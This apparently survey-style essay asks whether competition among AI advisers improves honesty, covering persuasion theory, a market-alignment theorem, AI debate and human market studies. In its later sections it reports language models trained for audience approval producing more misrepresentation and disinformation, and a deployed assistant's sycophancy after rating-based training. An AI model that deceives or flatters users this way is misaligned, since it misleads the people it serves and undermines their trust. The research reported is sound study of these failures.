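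Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, studied senders who can always add to what a receiver learns but can never remove what others have revealed. An outcome is therefore stable only if no sender wants the receiver to know more, and each additional sender might want that. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that adding senders never makes the set of stable outcomes less informative. Neither does making senders' interests less alike or having them choose independently instead of colluding.

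Competition that is "never less informative" may still bring no improvement. The result also requires advisers who can run any test they like, including tests that build on one another's. An adviser with exclusive data does not meet this condition, because its rivals cannot supply what it leaves out. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), which models advisers who each see a different part of the facts, also notes that the effect of competition depends on the information environment.

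Fei Li and Peter Norman showed in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (2018) that adding a sender can reduce what the receiver learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result also requires that the senders choose at the same time and don't randomise between tests. Li and Norman found that the result can fail if any of these requirements isn't met.

An invented case shows why timing matters. A patient needs either drug A or drug B, and the two are equally likely. The doctor orders a full course of a drug when more than 80% sure the patient needs it, orders a short trial when between 60% and 80% sure, and otherwise waits. The first adviser gets a payoff of 1 from a short trial, 0.5 from waiting and 0 from a full course. The second gets 1 if the doctor waits and 0 otherwise.

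On its own, the first adviser might run a test that is right 75% of the time, and the doctor would order a short trial of the drug the test favoured. But the second adviser can respond with a further test that usually brings the doctor's confidence back down to 60% and otherwise settles the matter, so the doctor either waits or orders a full course. The first adviser would then earn about 0.31 on average. It can get 0.5 by running no test, so it runs none, and the doctor learns nothing. If both advisers had to choose at the same time, the only stable outcome would be full information. A user who asks one AI system to criticise another's answer sets up a similar sequence if the system that gave the answer can anticipate the criticism.

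Other models give more encouraging results under narrower assumptions. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) found that senders with exactly opposed interests typically reveal everything, however many there are. In an ordinary decision, though, this requires the receiver to have a different best action for every possible state of the facts. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) found that senders promoting rival proposals each disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) found that two competing senders can be enough for full information when the receiver hears just one of them. This result depends on each sender thinking that its rival might share the receiver's interests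 completely.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that competition leads advisers to reveal more. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Two senders revealed more in total and the receivers earned more, but the senders did not reveal the full information that the theory had predicted.

### Advisers who are each biased in a different way

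*Emergent Alignment via Competition* extends this theory to conversations with AI systems. In its model, a user with several AI advisers must choose an action a, such as a treatment, whose value depends on facts y that she doesn't fully know. Her utility u(a, y) ranges from 0 to 1. Each adviser i has its own utility U_i(a, y), which also depends on her action, so the advisers compete to influence her decision. They gain nothing from simply being consulted.

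The game starts with all the advisers simultaneously committing to conversation rules. Each rule fixes how an adviser will respond to anything the user might say. Deploying a model with fixed weights and a fixed refusal policy is one such commitment. The user, who knows all the rules, then decides how to question the advisers and use their answers. A particular case comes up only after these choices are made. The user sees her part of the evidence and the advisers see theirs. She talks to each adviser privately, over several rounds, and then acts.

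None of the advisers has to share her goals. The model requires only market alignment, the condition that some weighted average of their goals comes close to hers:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every a and y

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest remaining gap across all actions and facts. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

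Let V* be the utility the user would get from a single adviser who shared her goals exactly. By the theorem, her utility V in every Nash equilibrium is at least V* − 2ε.

The proof asks what would happen if one adviser, i, switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could ignore all the others, so she would get at least V*. But in an equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so for each adviser

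expected U_i after the switch ≤ expected U_i in equilibrium.

Suppose that the switch leads to the same outcome whichever adviser makes it. All these inequalities then compare the same two outcomes, and they can be multiplied by the weights and added up. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities is therefore no higher after the switch than in equilibrium. By market alignment, this average is always within ε of u − c. It is at least V* − c − ε after the switch and at most V − c + ε in equilibrium, so

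V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, and hence V ≥ V* − 2ε.

Informally, if the user were doing much worse than V*, honest advice would raise the advisers' weighted average utility, so at least one adviser would gain by giving it.

The assumption that it doesn't matter who switches is restrictive. It holds if an aligned adviser could teach the user her best action, for example because its messages can hold everything the advisers know. It may fail if the conversation is too short for that.

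### Two medical advisers

Suppose a doctor consults two AI advisers about patients of three equally common types. The doctor cares only about the patient, and the invented numbers below show how much the doctor values each treatment.

| | Drug A | Drug B | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient who needs A** | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| **Patient who needs B** | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Patient best left alone** | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

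The maker of drug A sponsors the first adviser, which adds 0.2 to the value of any outcome in which the patient takes A. The seller of drug B sponsors the second adviser, which subtracts 0.2 from the same outcomes. For a patient who needs B, the first adviser values A at 0.75 and B at 0.70, so it prefers that the doctor wrongly choose A. The second adviser prefers the opposite mistake, in which a patient who needs A gets B.

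If each adviser has a weight of one half, the two biases cancel and the average equals the doctor's own utility, so ε is zero. In every equilibrium, the doctor therefore does as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, since each adviser has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. Every patient gets the right treatment, and the doctor averages 0.67.

If both advisers also have a bias of 0.1 towards treating, perhaps because both sponsors profit when doctors prescribe more, the average of their utilities exceeds the doctor's by 0.1 for either drug and matches it for no treatment. The constant c can split this difference, leaving an error ε of 0.05 in each case. The guarantee therefore weakens by 2ε, or 0.1, from 0.67 to 0.57.

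Some of that loss can occur. Suppose both advisers tell the doctor which patients need A but don't say which of the others need B and which are best left alone. The doctor then gives B to everyone who doesn't need A. For a patient best left alone, each adviser values B at 0.62 and no treatment at 0.60, so neither gains by identifying such patients. This is an equilibrium, and the doctor's average falls to 0.64. Competition does not correct a bias that all advisers share, even when they have not agreed to stay silent.

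A hospital might prefer to try several systems and then sign a contract with one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves the same guarantee of V* − 2ε for this variant, without the extra condition about who switches. If the chosen system gave the user less than V* − 2ε, any other adviser could win the contract by offering the aligned rule. The outcome would be the same whichever adviser offered it, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

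The losing providers in this variant still care what the hospital does, as a drug company would. The model doesn't cover a provider that cares only about its fee. Such a provider would have an even simpler reason to please the hospital, but only on whatever the trial measured.

The researchers also prove a guarantee for a less calculating user, who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly inferior action. The guarantee requires her information to overlap with the advisers' in a certain way, and its error terms shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. According to the paper's formulas, estimating the value of three treatments to within 0.05, with 99% reliability, could take about 6 × 10¹⁶ rounds. This is a worst-case bound and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem guarantees little for a consultation of ordinary length.

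### How closely can a mix of models match a person?

The theorem's result depends on ε being small. Rival sponsors may make it small, and so may random error in training. If developers all try to match the user's goals but err in different directions, the errors tend to average out as more models enter the market.

With three actions and three possible states of the facts, the paper's formula requires about 1,180 independently trained models to guarantee an ε of 0.05 with 95% probability, though this is again a worst-case figure. Independence is the more serious problem. Developers who use similar data and methods may well produce models that err in the same direction, and adding more of those models would not help.

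The researchers tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a target than single models do. In the first test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user by rating 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense. The advisers were 100 versions of the same model, each given a reworded form of the same instruction. The best weighted combination of advisers had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser's.

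The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the average human rating as the target. The best weighted combination of 100 model personas, with no negative weights, reduced the error by 75%, or by 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. Giving every persona equal weight did worse than using the best one alone. Results were similar when the personas came from six different starting points, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or fans of different genres for the films.

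A third test used the OpinionQA dataset to compare nine language models with individual Americans who had answered opinion surveys. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four survey topics, weighted combinations of the models again matched the respondents more closely than any single model did, and the match generally improved as more models were available.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts. They are weaker evidence that ε is small in a real market, because the theorem needs a bound on the worst error and the tests measured average error. The advisers in the ETHICS test were also rewordings of the user's own instruction, which makes close agreement much easier. The models also had no stake in what anyone did after they answered the questions.

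The researchers also simulated strategic advisers in the variant where the user picks one adviser. They used three small tables of utilities, one of them based on MovieLens, with up to five or six advisers. Each adviser began with the policy that would suit it best without rivals. The user chose the policy that was best for her. The advisers she had passed over then took turns making offers that both they and she preferred, until none could make another such offer.

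Her utility never fell below the guaranteed level, as the theorem requires, and was usually higher, though in a few cases it equaled the bound. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised it significantly. Much of the benefit can therefore come from the first rival.

### Many users with different goals

Real AI providers serve people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares markets where providers can tailor their AI to each user with markets where each provider gives all its users the same AI.

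With tailored models, every user gets close to what a perfectly aligned provider could give her using the information that all the relevant providers share. This requires each provider's interests to divide into separate parts, one for each user. For each user, some weighted mix of the parts that concern her must also match her utility. Only some of the providers have to meet this condition. The proof applies the earlier argument to each user separately. If any user were badly served, some provider could gain by treating her better without changing how it treated anyone else.

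A single provider can use tailoring to exploit each customer separately. In this model, rivalry reverses this effect. Collina and colleagues say something similar happens when competing firms set individual prices for each customer.

The guarantee can fail when everyone gets the same model. Suppose two investors could profit by knowing which of twenty shares will rise. Each gets 0.9 from picking the right share and 0.1 from staying out. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if the first investor picks the right share and 0.75 if the second stays out. Provider 2 gains 0.25 if the second investor picks the right share and 0.75 if the first stays out. Each provider would like to inform only one investor, but a public model informs both, which would bring the provider only 0.25. If both providers reveal nothing, both investors stay out and each provider gets 0.75. Neither provider would gain by changing what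 it reveals, so the investors get 0.1 each when they could have had 0.9.

Adding a user can cause similar harm. In another of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user the truth, giving her a utility of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather not inform, it stops informing either of them, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With a model tailored to each user, she would have kept her original guarantee.

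A stronger condition restores the guarantee for public models if each provider can reveal everything it knows. Each provider's utility must itself be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must be given some weight by at least one provider. A user can then lose at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives her.

Collina and colleagues estimated these quantities from OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. When they grouped people by political ideology, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and above 10,000 with the worst. At a value of 7, even an ε of 0.05 allows a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. Adding one or two more models to the market typically cut 1/λ by orders of magnitude. Very conservative respondents consistently remained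 the hardest ideological group to match.

Tailoring has drawbacks that the model leaves out. A system with detailed information about its user can also predict what she would like to hear, but users in the model never prefer a pleasing answer to a useful one.

### Known rules, capable users and independent advisers

In these models, the user knows every adviser's conversation rule before she starts, but a real user knows only how a system has behaved with her and with others. An adviser that is honest in ordinary cases and misleading in rare, valuable ones would look like an honest adviser until a rare case came up.

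Commitment also fits a fixed model better than it fits an agent that remembers and adapts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests that such agents may need a different theory, known as cheap talk, in which nobody commits to a rule in advance. The same applies to a provider that updates its model without telling the hospital after the hospital has signed.

To pick the best system after a trial, the user must also be able to judge how well she would do with each one. A hospital can do this for diagnoses that a later biopsy confirms. Trials are less useful for credence goods, such as advice whose quality never comes to light, for the same reason that reputation is. In the version where she consults everyone, she must instead draw correct conclusions from several strategic conversations at once. Earlier work by Hossain and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that even simpler versions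 of this problem are computationally hard in the worst case, both for the receiver and for anyone trying to find the senders' equilibrium.

The model leaves out collusion because a Nash equilibrium depends only on what one adviser could gain by changing its rule alone. The proof assumes that any adviser is free to switch to honest advice, so it no longer holds if a contract or a threat of retaliation prevents that.

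Market alignment also removes much of the motive for collusion. When ε is zero, anything that hurts the user lowers the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, so at least one of the advisers whose goals make up that average must lose. To keep that adviser quiet, the others would have to threaten it, though they might be able to compensate it instead if the weights are unequal.

But sellers often share interests that conflict with their customers'. The two sellers with inflated claims described earlier both gain from mutual silence, while their customers lose. No choice of weights makes their goals satisfy market alignment with a small ε. The theorem therefore gives good protection against advisers with conflicting biases, but very little in the markets where collusion is most tempting.

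### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest in which two AI systems take turns arguing about a question and a human judge declares a winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so one's gain is the other's loss. The researchers hoped honesty would be the best strategy because refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

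Market alignment doesn't explain why debate should work. The two debaters' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so their equally weighted average is constant and doesn't depend on what the judge needs. Debate depends on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. If that holds, the opposed payoffs help, because in a single debate the two systems have nothing to gain by colluding.

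Experiments suggest debate helps most when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline without debate, and language-model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked their quotes against the text, which gave the judges something close to the unforgeable evidence in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

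In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the judges already held strong views on COVID-19 or climate change. Judges who heard two opposing AI advisers were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser. The improvement was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument so long that even an honest opponent can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate to prevent this. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but the proof assumes that the overall conclusion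 doesn't depend on very small changes in those estimates.

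## When competition rewards claims that please rather than claims that are true

Customers who cannot discover a seller's faults or judge a rival's correction have to choose based on the claims themselves. The seller with the most attractive claim then wins, whether or not it is true.

Competition can reward pleasing claims over true ones even if nobody lies. Suppose several financial advisers each give an honest estimate of what a client's savings will earn next year. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the client hires whichever of two advisers gives the higher estimate, that estimate will be about 1 point too high on average. With ten advisers to choose from, the error grows to about 3 points, and with a hundred to about 5. If some advisers are habitually more optimistic than others, they will also be the ones who stay in business.

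A client could correct for this by comparing past estimates with actual returns. Most people don't have those records for the advice they buy, and an adviser that notices that high estimates win clients has a reason to raise its own.

### Customers who reason from anecdotes

In *The market for quacks*, Ran Spiegler (2006) modelled competition among quacks whose treatments do nothing. A patient recovers with the same probability α with or without treatment, and patients who understood this would never pay. Spiegler's patients instead judge each quack by a story about one former patient. If that person got better, they believe the treatment works, and if several quacks pass this test, they choose the cheapest.

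A short calculation gives the harm. Let recovery be worth 1 to a patient, and suppose each patient also hears one story about someone who went without treatment. A quack who charges the full value of 1 sells only to patients who heard that his patient recovered and that nobody else did. With n quacks in the market, the probability of this is α(1 − α)ⁿ. Price competition pushes each quack's profit down to that amount, so together they take

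n × α × (1 − α)ⁿ

from the average patient, who gets nothing in return.

| | 1 quack | 3 quacks | 10 quacks | 20 quacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30% recover anyway** | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| **10% recover anyway** | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Adding quacks increases patients' losses at first, because each one gives a patient another chance to hear a success story, but price competition eventually reduces those losses. When 30% of patients would recover without treatment, twenty quacks earn almost nothing, although about 70% of patients still buy a worthless treatment. Low prices help little when the product is advice that people act on. Many chatbots are already free, so price competition cannot make their bad advice less harmful.

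In an extended version of Spiegler's model, quacks choose which treatments to offer, and they make their treatments as different as possible to soften price competition. Spiegler also found that the loss persists under interventions that would drive low-quality firms out of an ordinary market. Similarly, some patent medicine brands of dubious value sold for a century or more in a fairly competitive market that honest doctors also served.

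Real sellers differ in quality, so word of mouth carries some information about them. In *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth*, Nora Szech (2011) models healers who differ in their ability to cure. Each patient hears a healer recommended with probability equal to that healer's cure rate. Healers know their own ability, and in one equilibrium the better ones charge more. Patients then choose the cheapest healer recommended to them, who is also the worst of those recommended.

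If cure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a patient's overall chance of a cure in this equilibrium is 33% with one healer, 51% with three, 38% with ten and 18% with fifty. A patient who could pick the best of ten healers would have a 91% chance. The model has other equilibria in which healers earn the same and patients fare differently, so the decline is possible but not inevitable. It can happen without any dishonesty if customers can compare prices much more easily than quality.

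Sellers can also make themselves harder to compare. In *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2005), Spiegler studied rational firms whose customers have a weak grasp of statistics. When competition increased, the firms obfuscated more, and their customers were no better off and sometimes worse off.

### Why a rival may not educate them

Carl Shapiro argued that competition should put a stop to this, because an honest firm could win customers by telling them the truth. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), showed why telling them may not be profitable.

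In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but then spend $20 on things such as parking and telephone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition for guests pushes the advertised price down to $80, so Hilton breaks even. A rival called Transparent could charge $100 for the room, give the extras away and warn everyone about Hilton's charges.

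A guest who hears the warning knows to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, which costs her $10 in inconvenience. Hilton then costs her $90 in all and Transparent costs $100, so she stays at Hilton. The campaign helps Hilton's guests and hurts Hilton but brings Transparent no customers, so Transparent has no reason to run it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. They think it explains why firms hide prices that would cost almost nothing to publish. Over a home printer's life, the ink could cost ten times as much as the machine, yet in one survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

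The argument requires that informed customers can take advantage of the seller that misled them. That is plausible when the seller hides charges. It would also be true of a free AI assistant that earned commissions by steering people towards sponsors' products, since a user who knew about the commissions could keep using the assistant and ignore its shopping tips. A paid rival that exposed the commissions might therefore win few subscribers.

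It is less plausible that competition rewards lies about quality. A patient who learns that a clinic's diagnoses are unreliable gains nothing by going back. An honest competitor has a motive to expose the clinic, and the remaining obstacle is that patients may not believe the accusation.

### Credit ratings, emissions tests, restaurant reviews and snow reports

Four field studies have measured how competition affects the accuracy of claims in human markets. Three found that it reduced accuracy, though one of those results is disputed. The fourth found no clear effect.

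A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on it, but the borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, grew in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less correlated with the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

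Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

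In a 2007 memorandum, the chief executive of Moody's suggested that competition between credit-rating agencies might penalise accuracy instead of promoting it (discussed in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, 2014).

The evidence on vehicle emissions tests is stronger because there is much more of it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage drivers use. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Reputation was effective in this market, but it rewarded leniency, because drivers knew whether a garage had passed their car and returned to garages that had.

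Competition can also corrupt the information that customers use to check a seller. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied Yelp reviews of restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp's software had hidden about 16% of the reviews as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when their reputation was weak, and more likely to have suspicious criticism when they faced more competition. Being flagged by the software is only a proxy for fraud, though data from a Yelp sting operation supported the main results. Some restaurants appear to have faked criticism of their rivals, even though exposure by rivals is supposed to protect customers.

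Ski resorts publish their own figures for fresh snow. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, found that resorts reported substantially more fresh snow at weekends, when more people can decide to drive up. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 23%. Snowfall doesn't depend on the day of the week, so the gap is hard to explain except as exaggeration. Resorts that stood to gain more from exaggerating exaggerated more. The number of competing resorts nearby made little difference in either direction.

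Towards the end of the period, a new feature in an iPhone app let skiers report conditions to one another from the slopes. Exaggeration fell sharply, especially at resorts with good iPhone reception. Previously, skiers could discover the truth only after making a long drive and buying a ticket. Once they could tell others the same morning, resorts gained little from inflating their reports.

Faster feedback can reduce misleading claims like the ski resorts' because those claims mislead the customers themselves, but it would not have made the garages stricter. An auditor that AI developers choose and pay to certify their own models would be in much the same position as the garages, and more competition among auditors could make certificates easier to get.

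### Language models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win customers, voters or followers. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers then read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, each with a different short biography (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). The other two tasks worked the same way, but with campaign speeches based on real candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

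El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded them. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several faults. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault.

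| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales misrepresentation, Qwen** | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| **Sales misrepresentation, Llama** | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Election disinformation, Qwen** | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| **Election disinformation, Llama** | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Election populism, Qwen** | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| **Election populism, Llama** | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
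| **Social media disinformation, Qwen** | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| **Social media disinformation, Llama** | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| **Unsafe encouragement, Qwen** | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| **Unsafe encouragement, Llama** | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase. The exception is Llama on social media, where disinformation fell by 15% or 29% depending on the training method. Some increases look large in relative terms because the starting rates were low. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. The most worrying figure in the study is Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled from 1.66% to 4.79%.

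The messages also became more persuasive. Two equally persuasive models would each win half of the choices. After training, the models won 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points more than that in the elections and social media tasks. In sales, Llama gained about 6 points and Qwen less than 1.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off between success and honesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57%, with a gain of only 0.08 points in sales.

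False claims can't explain most of Llama's success in sales either. Text feedback added misrepresentation to roughly three pitches in a thousand, while the model won about sixty more choices in a thousand. Most of the gain must have come from better writing or from emphasis that the check did not flag, so the dishonesty looks more like a by-product of learning to please.

The reliability of the small differences depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's checks, which agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 examples for most faults and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Ten clean examples per check are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would exceed the measured rate of misrepresentation. The researchers ran each check three times, which shows how much GPT-4o's verdicts vary but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

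The definitions are also rather loose. A post or speech counted as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source text, even if the number was correct. One trained model did change the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80, and another said a watch case had a silicone body, which the product description didn't mention. But the populism check looked for phrases such as "the system is broken", which aren't necessarily false.

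El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Sales misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average, and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The researchers showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products to see whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated figure. The reported p-value of about 0.00016 treats all 925 choices as independent, but the same people and pitches appear many times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers also measured only which pitch people liked, not whether they would have minded the false ones.

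*Moloch's Bargain* had no comparison group trained on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the change may have come from the fine-tuning itself. A monopolist that trained its model to please customers might have got the same result. The study also does not test reputation, because the simulated customers never received the product. They could not discover that the case wasn't silicone, complain about it or shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the effect.

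This makes the study a fair test of markets where customers never find out. It says much less about a shop that takes returns.

### Flattery in deployed assistants

Companies that run chatbots collect real users' approval in much the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, praising poor ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger.

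*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

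The episode shows that the usual commercial test, whether people like the new version, can favour a worse product. It doesn't prove that competition caused the flattery, since even a company without rivals would want satisfied users. The company corrected the flattery quickly because it was crude enough for users to notice and mock. An assistant that leaned slightly towards its user's side in every dispute might never have caused a scandal.

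*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and the automated judges used in training sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated it as better advice, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

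A company competing for users should worry about that combination, or could be tempted by it. The damage falls partly on someone outside the conversation, and a user who loses a friend may never realize that the advice contributed. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. Participants chose to talk to chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased, but considered the ones that challenged them highly biased. A rival chatbot that honestly corrects users may therefore seem less honest to them than one that agrees with them.

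People are less forgiving of flattery when they can check the answers. In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro (2024) had participants answer factual questions with help from either the ordinary ChatGPT or a version instructed to be sycophantic. Participants could verify the answers, and those with the sycophantic version trusted it less and relied on it less afterwards. Competition may therefore discourage flattery about facts that users can look up but reward it in advice about relationships, politics or business plans.

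Adding more providers would not help much if they all had an incentive to please users, because the market alignment theorem's guarantee covers only biases that offset one another. A provider could still build a business on frank advice for the minority who want it, but those customers would have to recognise frankness, and some would no doubt mistake rudeness for it.

### Are AI shopping agents harder to fool?

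If human customers are the weak point, AI agents that buy on their behalf might be the remedy. An agent can read every listing in full, remember every earlier purchase and compare a hundred offers without getting bored. It also has no vanity for sellers to flatter. But when millions of people use the same agent, sellers can study it and write listings that exploit its weaknesses.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reviews evidence that AI shopping agents have considerable weaknesses. In a benchmark called ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. The preference persisted when the agents received plain text instead of a web page. In Magentic Marketplace, another simulated market, agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that answering fast gave a seller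 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Affonso argues that such biases are easier to exploit than human ones because they are uniform. A trick that works on one shopper may fail on the next, but an agent responds to the same input in the same way across millions of purchases. Sellers will find the bias by trial and error, even if they don't understand it.

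He built a simulation to see what would follow. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices, and a platform decides the order in which an AI agent sees them. The agent is a formula and not a live language model. It scores each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The bonuses depend on the product's place in the list, any badge such as "Top Pick", how cleverly the seller has worded the description, and whether the platform shows a decoy beside it. First place adds 1.30 to the score. The entire difference in quality and price between the best and worst products adds only about 0.05.

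The platform can rank products by quality, by what sellers pay for prominence, or by a mixture. The platform and the sellers each learn, by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, what earns them the most. Affonso measured the customer's benefit as quality minus price and averaged it over 100 runs.

| | Customer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking by quality, plain descriptions** | 0.303 | |
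| **Only sellers learn** | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| **Only the platform learns** | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| **Both learn** | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Competition among sellers to write the most appealing descriptions left customers slightly better off, as long as the platform ranked products by quality. Better products had higher margins in this market, so their sellers earned more from each extra sale and put more into their descriptions. The agent's preference for products at the top of the page was also harmless under this ranking, because the best products were there. When the platform began to sell places in the list, the higher margins and the agent's preference for the top both hurt customers.

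The shift from helping customers to harming them was abrupt. When Affonso fixed the ranking rule himself, the sellers' tactics still helped customers even if payments counted for two thirds of the ranking and quality for one third, but they reduced customers' benefit by 69% when only payments counted. Customers who overruled half of the agent's choices still lost 15% when both sides learned.

Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", though the platform and its sellers aren't rivals. Both happen to profit from the same flaw in the agent, and neither holds back for fear of how the other will react. With an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from both sides learning at once fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

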